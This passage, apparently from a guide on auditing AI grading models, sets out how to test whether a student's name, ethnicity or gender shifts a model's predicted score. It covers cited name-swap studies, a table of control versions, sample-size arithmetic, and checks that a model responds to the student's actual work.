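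*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) did almost exactly this with writing. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rated four documents from 0 to 10 under filenames such as "Document.md", "Document_from_Sergey.md" and "Document_from_Chen.md". Each model rated each version 152 times, always in a new conversation.

On average, documents from "Chen" scored 0.00 to 0.05 points lower than the same documents from "Sergey". The difference was much larger for single documents. Gemini gave "Chen" 0.35 points less for a passage from a book and 0.24 points more for an answer to an economics exam question. Because an average near zero can hide differences that matter to individual students, the tester should use many records and report both the average effect and how much it varies between records.

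*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that decide how urgently emergency patients need care, adds two useful controls. It replaces some names with others from the same race and gender, and it runs some cases twice without changing anything. A full test of a student's record would then include these versions:

| Version of the record | What a change in the score would point to |
|---|---|
| Identical, run again | Random variation |
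| No name | An effect of having a name at all |
| Another name from the same group and gender | An effect of the particular name |
| A name from another group | An effect of ethnicity, if the change is larger than the ones above |
| Same name, different pronouns | An effect of gender |

Each version needs several names, since a difference between the predictions for Chen and Sergey may have to do with those two names rather than with Chinese and Russian students in general.

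The test also needs many repetitions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points at the 5% level, the tester needs about 16σ²/d² answers per version, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's answers to the same prompt. If σ is 5 points, detecting a difference of 1.5 points, the value of a blank answer on the AMC 10, takes about 175 answers per version. Collecting that many should be affordable, since Popov's 10,944 ratings in the first experiment cost about $36.

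The tester should send the record the same way the eventual user will. For one text without a name, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave average ratings of 3.6, 4.8 and 5.6, depending on whether the text was in the prompt or an uploaded file and which software sent it to the model. That 2-point range is far larger than any effect of a name in the study. The test is also worth repeating for each new model. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research on student selection in which the size and direction of the bias differed between versions of a model.

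A model that predicts 120 for everyone passes the name-swap test, as did the models that gave every worksheet full marks. The tester should therefore also keep the name and change the record, for example from 15 correct practice answers to 8. If the prediction hardly changes, the model is ignoring the student's work, and passing the name-swap test doesn't make its prediction useful.
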